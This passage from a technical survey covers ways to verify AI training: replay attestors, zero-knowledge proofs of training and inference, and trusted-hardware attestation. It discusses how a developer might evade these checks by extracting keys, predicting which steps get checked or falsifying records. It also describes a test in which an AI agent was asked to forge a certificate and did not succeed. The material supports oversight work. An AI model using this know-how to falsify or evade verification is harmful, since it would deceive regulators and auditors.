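In the main detection tests, Liu and Sharma replaced, added or removed training sequences while the attestor checked 1% of the steps. Detection rates closely matched the theory, and detection was nearly certain at contamination levels that other researchers have found sufficient for poisoning. The attacks were spread evenly over the run, so the tests don't show how well the method would catch the same amount of poison concentrated in a few steps. The method also caught added sequences, which Choi and colleagues' memorization tests rarely detect. A 2026 scheme by Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia, which saves the full training state so that it can replay any step, slowed training far more than Liu and Sharma's method.

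The largest model had 2.02 billion weights, divided between two GPUs. Producing the certificate increased the running time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Most of the extra time went into copying the optimizer state and writing the records. Some of the copying took place during communication between the GPUs, when they would otherwise have been waiting. In a short test, the training loss was identical with and without the software.

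These are low overheads for a record of every step. But the timing runs covered only about 100 million tokens, whereas Open-1B trained on 4,000 times as many, and large developers use thousands of GPUs instead of two. Liu and Sharma found that the time and memory grew steadily with model size between 100 million and 2 billion weights. That is encouraging, but it is little help in predicting how the software would handle frequent hardware failures on a large cluster.

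### Whether the trainer can tamper with the attestor

The method depends on the attestor, which runs on a computer that the trainer owns. A trainer who extracted the main signing key could sign an entirely invented certificate. A trainer who could predict the random choices would know which steps were safe to falsify.

Liu and Sharma protect the attestor by obfuscating its code, which means scrambling it so that it is hard to understand or change. They also use white-box cryptography, which blends secret keys into a program so that even someone who can read and run the program should be unable to extract the keys. They assume that the trainer cannot copy, imitate or alter the attestor without being noticed, and their soundness theorem does not hold without this assumption.

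There is little evidence for this assumption. Liu and Sharma gave the software to an AI agent running the Chinese model Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a false certificate. It had not succeeded after eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit. A developer could work on the problem for months with stronger models, and would need to succeed only once. Some of the attestor's functions also share a Python process with the trainer's own code. The attestor checks that nobody has modified them, but Liu and Sharma call this protection "best-effort".

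They also assume that the trainer has only an ordinary user's access to the computer. A developer also controls the operating system and GPU drivers, and might use them to give the attestor false results.

The protection may be enough for the public leaderboard that Liu and Sharma run, where researchers can compare certified models. A regulator facing a determined developer would need stronger protection. Liu and Sharma suggest replacing the obfuscation with a cryptographic proof that the attestor ran correctly, though this would be slower. A secure processor could serve the same purpose. Neither would verify the starting weights, which this method, like *ReplayAudit*, takes as given.

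### Replaying reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a verifier can replay the updates as before if the record includes the rollouts (the answers the model wrote during training) and their scores. Liu and Sharma's method works with any sealed update program, so it could in principle cover these updates. But the updates would also replay perfectly if the developer had made up the rollouts. The developer could label text from an undeclared dataset, or answers from a competitor's model, as the model's own. To rule this out, the verifier has to regenerate the rollouts from the recorded prompts, weights and random seeds.

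Regenerating rollouts exactly is difficult because developers usually produce them with one program and calculate updates with another. Rhyner and colleagues point out that the two programs often divide the work differently, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The answer to a prompt can also depend on which other prompts the computer processes at the same time. Software that removes this dependence loses about 20% of matrix-multiplication speed, according to a figure cited in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*. Engineers can now make both programs deterministic. vLLM's *Reproducibility* page, in the documentation for software called vime, lists the settings for combining deterministic modes of vLLM, which runs the model, and Megatron-LM, which trains it. The page also provides a script for reinforcement learning on a model with 0.5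 billion weights.

Many developers also let the two programs run at the same time without waiting for each other. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes one such system, which trains a model to gain administrator rights on Linux computers. Each rollout can include up to 20 rounds of tool use, and the training program may update the weights several times before it receives the rollout. It therefore adjusts for the difference between each token's old and new probabilities. If version 102 of the weights generated an answer that the developer used to update version 105, the verifier needs version 102 to regenerate the answer and version 105 to replay the update.

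A complete record of such a run would contain, for every rollout:

- the prompt, the random seed and the version of the weights
- the tokens and the probabilities that the first program gave them
- every command sent to a tool and every response
- the score, and the exact code or model that produced it
- the point at which the training program received the rollout

If the tool is a simulation, the verifier can run it again. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) reran two simulated environments, repeating every recorded action from the saved seeds and requiring exactly the same states and rewards. According to the paper, a match does not establish that the declared training procedure produced the record. Outside tools are harder to check, because a web search may return different results a day later. The verifier then has to trust the recorded response, unless the search company signed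 it.

A developer that kept no such record would struggle to prove its claims later by testing the finished model. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) notes that prompts the model could already answer well cause only small updates and so leave weak traces in the weights.

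## Zero-knowledge proofs of training, 2023 to 2026

In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the prover commits to its data and weights, computes a proof that the declared training leads from the first weights to the last, and gives the verifier only the commitments and the proof. The verifier doesn't need to see the data and weights, as it would in replay, or trust a program on the trainer's own computer, as it would in Liu and Sharma's version of replay. If the proof covers every step, the verifier is as likely to reject training with one false step as training with a thousand. The proofs are difficult to produce because they require so much computation. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that in one system for fine-tuning language models, proving a step takes about a thousand times as long as performing it.

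### A training step as a set of equations

Most proof systems work with whole numbers, so the prover first rewrites the training step as equations between them. In the one-weight model described earlier, a step with input 3, desired output 9 and learning rate 0.01 moved the weight from 2 to 2.18. Counted in hundredths, the old weight W is 200, the new weight W′ is 218 and the desired output is 900. Three equations describe the step:

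E = 3W − 900

G = 2 × 3 × E

100(W′ − W) + G = 0

E is the error, here −300, and G is the gradient, here −1,800. The last equation becomes 1,800 − 1,800 = 0. It would fail if the prover claimed a new weight of 219. The numbers in this example divide evenly. When a division leaves a remainder, the prover rounds and adds equations showing that the remainder is small enough.

The arithmetic uses a finite field, where numbers wrap around at a large prime, as hours do on a clock. If the prime were 10,007, −300 would become 9,707 and −1,800 would become 8,207, and all three equations would still hold. Real systems use primes of 31 to about 256 bits. Field arithmetic never rounds, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. It also makes random checks very effective, because two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few values. A verifier that compares them at one value chosen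 at random from billions will almost certainly detect the difference.

### Checking a long sum without adding it up

Most of the arithmetic in a training step is matrix multiplication, and every entry of a matrix product is a long sum of products. A method called sumcheck lets the verifier check such a sum with very little work. Suppose the prover claims that

1×5 + 2×6 + 3×7 + 4×8 = 70

The prover draws straight lines between the first and second half of each list. The line from 1 to 3 is 1 + 2X, which gives 1 at X = 0 and 3 at X = 1. The other lines are 2 + 2X, 5 + 2X and 6 + 2X. The prover multiplies them in pairs and sends the verifier the result:

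g(X) = (1 + 2X)(5 + 2X) + (2 + 2X)(6 + 2X) = 17 + 28X + 8X²

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 17 + 53 = 70. Then it picks a random value for X, say 3, and calculates g(3) = 173. At X = 3 the lines give two shorter lists, (7, 8) and (11, 12), and 7×11 + 8×12 = 173. The claim now covers two products instead of four. Another round, with 5 as the random value, leaves a single product, 12 × 16 = 192.

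The verifier never needs to see the lists. It only needs to know that the random values 3 and 5 turn them into 12 and 16, which the prover can show with a type of commitment designed for this purpose. A prover who claimed a total of 71 would have to send a different quadratic in the first round, which could match the true one at no more than two values of X. With a 31-bit prime, the verifier would pick one of those values about once in a billion attempts. Each round halves the lists, so a sum of a million products takes 20 rounds.

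To check a whole matrix product, the verifier combines all its entries into one sum with random multipliers. Xia and colleagues note that the prover's work then grows only in proportion to the number of entries in the matrices, although multiplying them takes far more operations. Sumcheck itself is therefore efficient. The proofs are slow because GPUs are built for low-precision arithmetic, not for large whole numbers, and because the prover must account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion weights, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and it fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only by handling one layer at a time.

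### Lookup tables and chains of steps

Training uses some functions, such as the exponentials in attention and the square roots in AdamW, that are not sums of products. For these, the prover and verifier agree on a public table that pairs each possible input with the correct output, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. The table for a function of one 16-bit number has 65,536 rows. Gradient calculations need tables too, and *VeriLoRA* (2025) devotes much of its design to them.

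The proof of a step covers the forward pass, the gradients and the weight update. The next proof starts from the weight commitment that ended the previous one, so the prover cannot swap the weights between steps. For a million steps, the verifier would have to check a million proofs, but the prover can avoid this with recursion. Checking a proof is a computation, so the proof of step 2 can include a check of the proof of step 1, the proof of step 3 can include a check of the proof of step 2, and so on. The verifier then checks only the final proof.

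### From a thousand weights to 13 billion

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first practical protocols and used them to prove the training of a simple classifier, a logistic regression with about a thousand weights. *zkDL* (2023) covers the training of image networks with tens of millions of weights, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026). In 2024, a system called Kaizen proved complete gradient-descent steps for an image classifier. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), Kaizen's main advance is the way it joins the proofs of many steps.

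ZKAudit, also from 2024, adds a second stage for audits. According to the survey, the developer first proves that its committed weights came from training on its committed data. Auditors can then request the result of any function they choose, such as a search for a copyrighted work, and receive it with a proof. However, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *zkLLMPoT* that ZKAudit's auditor must see or rerun the training. The survey's account fits the original paper's title, *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, much better.

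Later systems turned to language models by proving a much smaller kind of training, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. A typical adapter for a frozen matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, or 16.8 million weights, has 65,536 weights. The table uses figures that Liang and colleagues and Xia and colleagues compiled. The systems ran on different hardware, so only large differences between their results are meaningful.

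| System | Model | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | 10 minutes, plus an hour for commitments |
| Kaizen, 2024 | Image classifier, 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds per step |
| ZKAudit, 2024 | Image classifier, 3.5 million weights | 328 seconds per step |
| *VeriLoRA*, 2025 | Language models, 3 to 13 billion weights, adapter only | 122 to 249 seconds per step |
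| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, 2025 | Language model, adapter only | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step |

When Xia and colleagues ran *VeriLoRA*'s software themselves, a step on a model with 13 billion weights took 327 seconds with an input of 2,048 tokens. Checking the proofs took 14% to 31% as long as producing them, which is a heavy burden for a verifier, so combining the proofs is important. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* combines its proofs, and a verifier can check the result in less than 200 milliseconds.

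These proving times are tolerable for a short fine-tuning job. At 250 seconds per step, a job of 1,000 steps would take one prover about three days, and a million steps would take about eight years. A developer that had saved the state at every step could divide the million steps among a thousand provers and finish in three days. The total computation would be the same. If proving always took a thousand times as long as training, a run that cost $100 million would cost $100 billion to prove.

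Pre-training would probably be harder to prove than LoRA fine-tuning. Open-1B's batches held over 2,000 times as many tokens as the longest test by Xia and colleagues. Pre-training also changes all the weights at every step, so the prover would have to commit to them again each time, whereas a LoRA prover commits to the frozen weights once. Liang and colleagues needed about 124 to 142 seconds on one GPU to commit to a billion weights. At that rate, each commitment to 405 billion weights would take 14 to 16 hours.

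### Whole numbers in the proof, rounded numbers on the chip

All of these language-model systems convert the model to whole numbers before proving anything. Proving the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs perform takes far more work, because each addition needs further equations to align, round and rescale the numbers. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) compares the two for one token passing through one of a model's 48 blocks. The whole-number proof took 95 seconds, while the floating-point proof would have taken about 34 hours, extrapolating from a few columns of each matrix. A floating-point proof of all 48 blocks would have taken about 67 days.

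The whole-number version may be close enough for a single answer from a model. But small rounding differences grow over a training run, so a whole-number copy of the run would end with different weights from those the GPUs produced. The developer would have to either release the weights from the proved computation or do the original training in whole-number arithmetic.

The low-precision formats that Rhyner and colleagues studied might narrow this gap, because sumcheck works on sums that need no rounding.

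### Proving the result instead of the path

The work of proving a training path grows with the number of steps. Proving something about the finished model would take much less computation, and for simple models this can be enough to settle the claim. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) prove that a model lies within a stated distance of the mathematically best one for its committed data. The size of the statement does not depend on the number of training steps.

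The one-weight model shows how this is possible. Its loss is (3w − 9)², which is lowest at w = 3, and its gradient is 18(w − 3). Anyone who knows that the gradient at the final weight is −14.76 can divide it by 18 to find that the weight is 0.82 below the best value, whatever path the training took.

Another reason Tan and colleagues avoided proving every training step is that a prover could try many random seeds, keep the one that gives the bias it wants, and still pass. Choi and colleagues limited this by deriving the seed from the data. Tan and colleagues instead prove that the trained model is close to the best model, which makes the choice of seed nearly irrelevant. But their method covers only convex problems, in which the loss has a single valley, so it excludes deep networks.

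For language models, Liang and colleagues replace the best possible model with a test. The procedure, published in October 2026, has a fixed order:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, normally the loss on text, and a range of acceptable values.
2. The developer commits to its weights and to the declared architecture.
3. The auditor chooses the test text.
4. The developer runs the model on the text and proves that the committed weights give the stated loss.

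The developer commits to the model before seeing the text, so it cannot adapt the model to the text. The auditor never sees the weights, and the amount of work does not depend on the number of training steps.

Liang and colleagues estimate that, with 512 tokens of text, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion. They timed the separate operations on artificial numbers, interpolated some values and added up the results, but did not time a complete proof for a real model. The commitment takes another two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models, and the developer can reuse it in later audits.

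The name, which stands for "zero-knowledge proof of training", is misleading. An accepted proof does not show what data the developer used, which weights it started from, what objective, optimizer and settings it chose, how many steps it ran or how much computing power they took. It also does not show that the developer trained the model, because a company that had copied a rival's weights would pass the same test. The proof takes so little time because it leaves out the gradient calculation and the weight updates.

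It does support the claim about architecture, though the proof concerns a whole-number copy of the weights. It can also show that a customer got some improvement for its money. In published results that Liang and colleagues cite, further training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, a large enough drop for this test to detect. An auditor can also use the model's loss on a suspected text to test whether the model was trained on it (membership inference), with the limits described earlier.

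### Could proofs of the path work for the largest models?

Shavit wrote in 2023 that cryptographic proofs could not efficiently handle long sequences of updates to models with billions of weights. Baker and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker's group estimated an overhead of about 500,000 times the training itself and expected that developers would have to reveal their architectures.

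In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accepted this verdict on existing systems but argued that a different design could avoid both problems. They propose to prove only random samples of the run, to check the chips' floating-point arithmetic directly, and to keep the architecture in a private specification of which the auditor sees only a hash. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The developer publishes a hash that covers the specification of a training step, the dataset and the starting weights.
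2. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset. The developer trains for one step on them and proves that the result follows the specification.
3. During training, the chips hash six intermediate results per layer at every step. Separate devices hash the traffic between servers, so that the developer cannot invent records of computation that never took place.
4. Once the record is final, the auditor picks random steps, parts of the model and entries within them. The developer reruns those steps and proves that the chosen entries are correct.

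The proofs can also include a running total of arithmetic operations, and would fail if the total exceeded a limit the developer declared in advance. This would be useful for laws based on computing power, although the limit applies only to the declared run.

Sumcheck doesn't help here because floating-point sums depend on the order of addition. The proof has to repeat each selected sum in the order the chip used, which takes about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition. For one large matrix product in Llama 3.1 405B, checking all 33.6 million entries would take about 50 trillion equations, while checking 4,605 random entries takes about 7 billion. A sample of this size has about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing every wrong entry if at least 1% are wrong, but only about a 1 in 7,300 chance of including a single wrong entry.

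The two sides' headline figures, 500,000-fold and 2% to 10%, measure different things. The 500,000-fold figure is for proving the training with existing methods. The 2% to 10% figure is the extra load on the training cluster and excludes producing the proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put proof production at a fraction of a percent of the training budget, for a mix of challenges of different sizes.

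The paper's estimates suggest that only a few steps could practically be proved. A proof for one step of the 405-billion-weight model takes about 26 trillion equations, even with sampling. At the assumed rate of a million equations per second per GPU, this is about 7,200 GPU-hours. The paper puts the whole run at roughly 10 million GPU-hours, or an average of 10 per step if the run had a million steps. Proving a step would then take about 700 times as much GPU time as performing it. To have a 95% chance of catching a developer that falsified 1% of its steps, the auditor would need about 300 such proofs, which would take 22% as much computation as the run.

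Smaller challenges would not improve these odds against a developer who cheated carefully. A proof for one layer takes less than a hundredth of the computation of a proof for the whole step, but the developer could confine the inconsistency in each false step to one of the model's 126 layers. The estimate also assumes only 2,048 tokens per step. Each entry of the gradient for a weight matrix is a sum over all the tokens in the batch, so proofs for batches of millions of tokens would need many more equations, unless the auditor also sampled within the batch.

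Most of the other figures are estimates too.

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from deterministic training | 1.6% to 8.2% | Llama model with 7 billion weights on 8 H100 chips |
| Slowdown of the gradient calculation for attention alone | 23% to 82%, rising with input length | Existing software in deterministic mode |
| Slowdown from hashing intermediate results | 0.5% to 1.5% | Estimate for software not yet written |
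| Total burden on the trainer at 405 billion weights | 2% to 10% | Estimate |
| Equations per multiplication and addition | About 90, possibly 50 to 150 | Estimate |
| Time to a deployable prototype | About 36 months | Estimate |

The determinism figures are encouraging and consistent with the low overheads that other teams have reported for identical hardware, but they apply to only one way of dividing a model among chips. Very large models also need tensor parallelism, which splits single layers across several chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes its use for the 405-billion-weight model used for the estimates. Making communication between chips that share a layer deterministic currently reduces its bandwidth by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose new software to avoid this loss.

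The hashing estimate is less certain. In the tests behind it, reading the intermediate results from memory slowed training by 0.2%, and a simple program that processed them added between 1.6% and 3.3%. The proposed hash function does more work than that program. Xia and colleagues found that a closely related function is limited by how fast a GPU can issue instructions, so it would compete with training for the GPU's time.

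Honest developers could also fail the check, because chips occasionally produce a wrong result without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 such errors in a run of this size. In a proof that requires every bit to match, a hardware error looks the same as minor cheating.

The design covers only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which send each token through a few selected parts of the network. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, and the traffic between chips inside one server. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe these as extensions rather than redesigns. That seems fair for mixture-of-experts models, where the developer would also commit to which parts each token uses. But for reinforcement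 learning, the proof would have to cover how every rollout was generated, and also how the scoring model was trained if there is one.

The paper lists 13 open problems. It identifies the riskiest as proving the complete gradient calculation of a language model in native floating-point arithmetic, which it says nobody has done, and sets a transformer with a million weights as a first target. If such a proof turned out to be impossible, the protocol would need a new design. Despite the paper's title, the proposal is a research plan, and the largest model for which anyone has proved a training step in this way is still less than a millionth of the size of the largest models.

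### Proving which model is being served

A proof of training ends in a commitment to the final weights. This is of little use to the public if the company then serves a different model. Proofs of inference could address this problem, because they show that the weights behind a given commitment produced a given answer.

These proofs have improved quickly. In 2024, a system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights, or about 2.5 tokens per second. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, developed with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. It proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100 chip for Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights that uses 17 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve,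 its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that a proof for 1,024 tokens takes up 18.78 megabytes, that a verifier can check it in about 17 seconds without a GPU, and that proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving.

Anthropic says one possible use is checking compliance with "AI pacing requirements" (limits on the speed of AI development). Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, says regulators could use the proofs to confirm that a company's chips are serving a model and to enforce a rule that companies serve only approved models. A company could not prove every answer at 70 times the normal cost, but a regulator could demand proofs for a random sample after the company had committed to its answers.

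This speed does not carry over to training. FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to the model's weights, and that commitment can then be used for about 16 million requests. Training changes the weights at every step, so each step would need a new commitment. At 39 minutes each, a million commitments would take 74 years.

The assurance also depends on the software. The team proved the protocol sound in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and wrote a slow reference verifier in it. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the code people will run match exactly.

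FlashProve also has the whole-number problem. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that ordinary serving software can diverge from the whole-number model on long texts, or when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely. An honest provider then cannot produce a proof for the answer it gave. *Sable* (2026) concludes that the provider must serve exactly the whole-number function that it proves. *FlashProve-Next* instead leaves the serving software unchanged, records the real floating-point computation, and proves randomly chosen blocks of it, allowing each a margin for rounding. With the default settings, a provider could falsify just under half of the computation for every answer without any risk. Reducing that share to a tenth takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving. The default settings are enough to catch a provider that answers with a smaller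 model, because every block would then be wrong.

A proof of training can be joined to a proof of inference only if both refer to the same weights, and usually they would not. Developers often compress a model before serving it, and the FlashProve tests used a version of Maverick with 4-bit weights. The developer would also need to prove that the compressed weights came from the trained ones by a declared rule, but only once per release. A regulator would also have to know about every server that runs the model, because a company could answer some customers from a machine for which it offers no proofs.

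## Secure hardware and signed training records, 2023 to 2026

Secure hardware can give a verifier some of the assurance of a zero-knowledge proof with far less computation. The developer trains inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. The processor then signs an attestation, a statement of what program ran and on what inputs. The attestation covers every step, so the verifier does not have to sample steps or allow for rounding noise. The data and weights also stay secret. However, the verifier has to trust the processor's manufacturer and know what the attested program does.

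### How a chip attests to the code it runs

Details differ between manufacturers, but the usual steps are:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer fixes a secret key in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, permanent code in the chip hashes the first piece of software before running it. That piece hashes the next, and so on up to the operating system. This is measured boot.
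3. The system hashes the program that the owner loads, in this case the training program.
4. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs a report that contains this number and the hashes.
5. The verifier uses the certificate to trace the signature back to the manufacturer, then compares the hashes with the values it expects.

The random number stops the owner from passing off an old report as new. In many designs, the hashes go into registers that software can add to but not overwrite. To add a component, the chip calculates

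new value = H(old value ∘ hash of the component)

where H again stands for hashing and ∘ for joining. Changing one byte of one driver changes the final value, and loading the correct driver afterwards doesn't restore it.

Most training computation runs on GPUs, which the host processor's protected area does not cover. Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, was the first GPU family with a protected mode, according to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reconstructs how such a GPU attests. The GPU derives the key that signs its reports from its factory secret and measurements of its firmware, so altered firmware would produce a different key. Each report holds 64 records with hashes of components such as firmware and configuration. A program in the host's protected area asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of the certificates,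 downloads Nvidia's signed list of correct hashes, and rejects the GPU if any hash in the report differs. The GPU and the host also agree on secret keys to protect data passing between them.

The GPU's report identifies its firmware and driver, but only the host processor's report identifies the training program, so a verifier needs both. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) combines them on a machine with an Intel processor and one H100. Its software hashes the inputs as it loads them, runs the training and hashes the finished model. It then passes these hashes, the GPU's report and the random number to the processor, which adds a hash of the software itself and seals everything with a code that only the processor can compute. A separate protected program checks the seal and signs the report.

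Large training datasets do not fit in protected memory. They stay on an ordinary disk, where the owner could swap a file after the software had hashed it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment the training program reads it. Training programs usually read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would come out differently for each order. Chantasantitam and colleagues multiply the hashes instead, because the order of the factors doesn't affect a product:

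h(d₁ ∘ 1) × h(d₂ ∘ 2) × … × h(dₙ ∘ n), modulo a large prime

The hash of each record dᵢ includes its position i, so the owner cannot swap two records without changing the product. Hashing took about 2.4 milliseconds per record and added 5.6% to the training time of a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. At that speed, a single process would need 11 days to hash Open-1B's 400 billion tokens in records of 1,024 tokens. Forty-eight processes, one for each GPU, would need five and a half hours of a 27.8-day run.

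### From one GPU to a whole training job

In a large run, many servers combine their gradients at every step. If one of them could join without attesting, it could contribute gradients from an undeclared dataset while every other server's report remained genuine. Each server must therefore check the others' reports before accepting their gradients. For a whole job, the record has to cover:

- the software on every server, and the firmware and settings of every GPU
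- the links between GPUs and between servers
- the training program, its settings and the starting weights
- every record of data that any server read
- the weights and optimizer state at every stop and restart
- the final weights

The state at each restart must match the state at the previous stop, or the developer could have trained on something else in between.

A training run the size of Llama 3 405B's, with eight GPUs per server, would need 2,000 server reports and 16,000 GPU reports at the start, and more whenever engineers replaced a machine. That number should be manageable, since PAL\*M took about a second to produce each attestation.

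Protecting the links between GPUs takes more time. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) explains that data moving between GPUs must be encrypted and authenticated because someone could tap the wires. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained models with about 41 and 43 billion weights on one server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. They found an overhead of 10% to 13%, which they attribute entirely to encrypted communication between the GPUs. Both work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, but their design was sound because they compared the same machine with protection on and off.

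They did not measure traffic between servers, which every very large training run depends on. Chantasantitam and colleagues also leave training across several machines to future work. FAR.AI, a research organisation that co-hosted a meeting on verification in May 2026, reports in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) that current implementations are typically unsuitable for large-scale training of the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

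### Systems that bind a model to its inputs

In 2024, Aguirre and Millet presented AICert for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and the start-up Mithril Security. AICert relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component in most servers that stores the hashes from measured boot. Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* describes how AICert puts the hashes of the base model and other inputs in one register and the hashes of the finished weights in another, then requests a signed report of all the registers. The verification software compares the boot hashes with known values, but users have to check for themselves that the input and output hashes match those of the files they expect. During fine-tuning, the training software has no outside connection, so it cannot fetch another dataset.

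A TPM does not shield a program's memory while the program runs. AICert's TPM is also virtual: the cloud company supplies it in software, so Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* counts that company as trusted. Trusting the server's operator is reasonable if a start-up rents a server from Microsoft, but not if a developer runs its own data centre.

Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could use AICert to confirm that fine-tuning involved no copyrighted data and introduced no backdoor. According to the technical documentation, however, the certificate establishes only that certain code ran on certain data, and someone has to inspect both separately.

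Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, put the training itself in a protected area. Their system backs up "property cards", the short documents in which developers describe their models and datasets. For training, it signs four hashes together:

Sign( h(model), h(architecture), h(dataset), h(configuration) )

Other protected programs sign statements about the dataset's composition, the model's accuracy and its individual answers. All the statements identify models and datasets by hash, so a verifier can link them. For example, the verifier could confirm that an answer came from a certain model, that the model was trained on a certain dataset, and that women made up half of the people in that dataset.

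Laminator added at most 0.32% to the running time, but it ran on an ordinary processor without a GPU. Training its largest model, which had 14.7 million weights, took nearly 11 hours for ten passes through 11,852 small photographs.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) extends the record to cover a model's whole history. Each stage, such as data preparation or fine-tuning, produces a signed statement that includes the hashes of the statements for its inputs. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents an open-source training platform that automatically generates a "bill of materials", a structured list of everything that went into a model.

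The scheme that Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose does not require secure hardware. The developer signs claims about:

- the versions of the datasets and the way it sampled from them
- the training code and configuration
- the software libraries and environment
- the optimizer, learning rate, batch size and random seeds
- the type of chip and its drivers
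- the start and end times, the training logs and the hash of the finished model

Before an organisation uses the model, an automatic gate checks the signatures and scans the files for malicious code. It then admits the model, blocks it or sets it aside for a person to examine. This would help a company that downloads models from strangers. The four-page paper proposes this design but does not report a test of it.

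| System | Protection | Largest model | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AICert | Virtual TPM, one A100 GPU | 1.1 billion weights, fine-tuning (documentation example) | "No slowdown", without measurements |
| Laminator | Intel processor only | 14.7 million weights, full training | At most 0.32% |
| Atlas | Intel processor; GPU not attested | 2 billion weights, fine-tuning | Under 8% |
| PAL\*M | Intel processor and one H100 | 124 million weights, full training | 0.01% to 5.6% |
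| PAL\*M | Intel processor and one H100 | 8 billion weights, fine-tuning with small added matrices | 0.2% to 1.4% |
| *Attesting LLM Pipelines* | Signatures only | None | Not measured |

The figures for Laminator and PAL\*M leave out the slowdown from the protected area itself, because both teams compared training inside it with and without the extra hashing. Asad and Grunseid measured only the slowdown that PAL\*M leaves out. A developer would incur the slowdowns from both the protected area and the hashing, which together might add 10% to 20% to training time on a single server.

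### Who signs the record

The signature on a training record can come from the developer, from an outside party that notes when it received the record, or from hardware running measured code. Suppose a developer trains a model on a news archive and pirated novels but records the data as "licensed news articles". Whether the signature exposes this depends on how the developer falsified the record.

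| What the developer did | Developer's signature | Outside timestamp | Hardware signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the entry after the run | Not caught | Caught | Caught |
| Entered the hash of the news archive alone, before the run | Not caught | Not caught | Caught |
| Entered the true hash with a false description | Not caught | Not caught | Caught only if someone examines the data |

The developer's signature establishes who made a claim and that nobody else has altered it. If the claim is later found to be false, the signature is useful in court because the developer cannot easily deny having made the claim. But the developer can sign a false entry as easily as a true one, and can replace the entry later unless someone has kept a copy.

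An outside timestamp prevents such replacement. Atlas puts signed statements into a transparency log, a Merkle tree that accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to change old ones unnoticed. The log's operator can work from hashes without seeing the training data. Sigstore, the signing service that Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos chose, also has one. But if the developer enters a false hash from the start, the log will preserve it.

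With a hardware signature, the measured program, rather than the developer, calculates the hash from the data it loads. The hash would therefore cover the novels as well and would not match that of the news archive. The developer could still label the correct hash "licensed news articles". To check the label, the verifier could have the developer run another attested program on the same dataset, such as one that searches for passages from known novels. The result would include the same dataset hash as the training record, and the verifier would not need to see the data. No program can establish whether a publisher granted a licence, so Duddu and colleagues rely on certificates from outside organisations for such facts.

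A hardware signature also covers cases that are difficult for other methods. If the measured program performs the whole run, detection doesn't depend on how many steps are false, as with a zero-knowledge proof of every step. If the program also generates the starting weights from a seed, the verifier knows that they did not come from an earlier model. In reinforcement learning, the program could produce and score the rollouts itself, so nobody would have to regenerate them. None of these teams tested this.

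The record covers only the attested job, so it does not show work done on other chips. If the developer trains the model further elsewhere, the hash of the released weights will no longer match the one in the record, but someone has to compare the two to detect the change.

### Objections and replies

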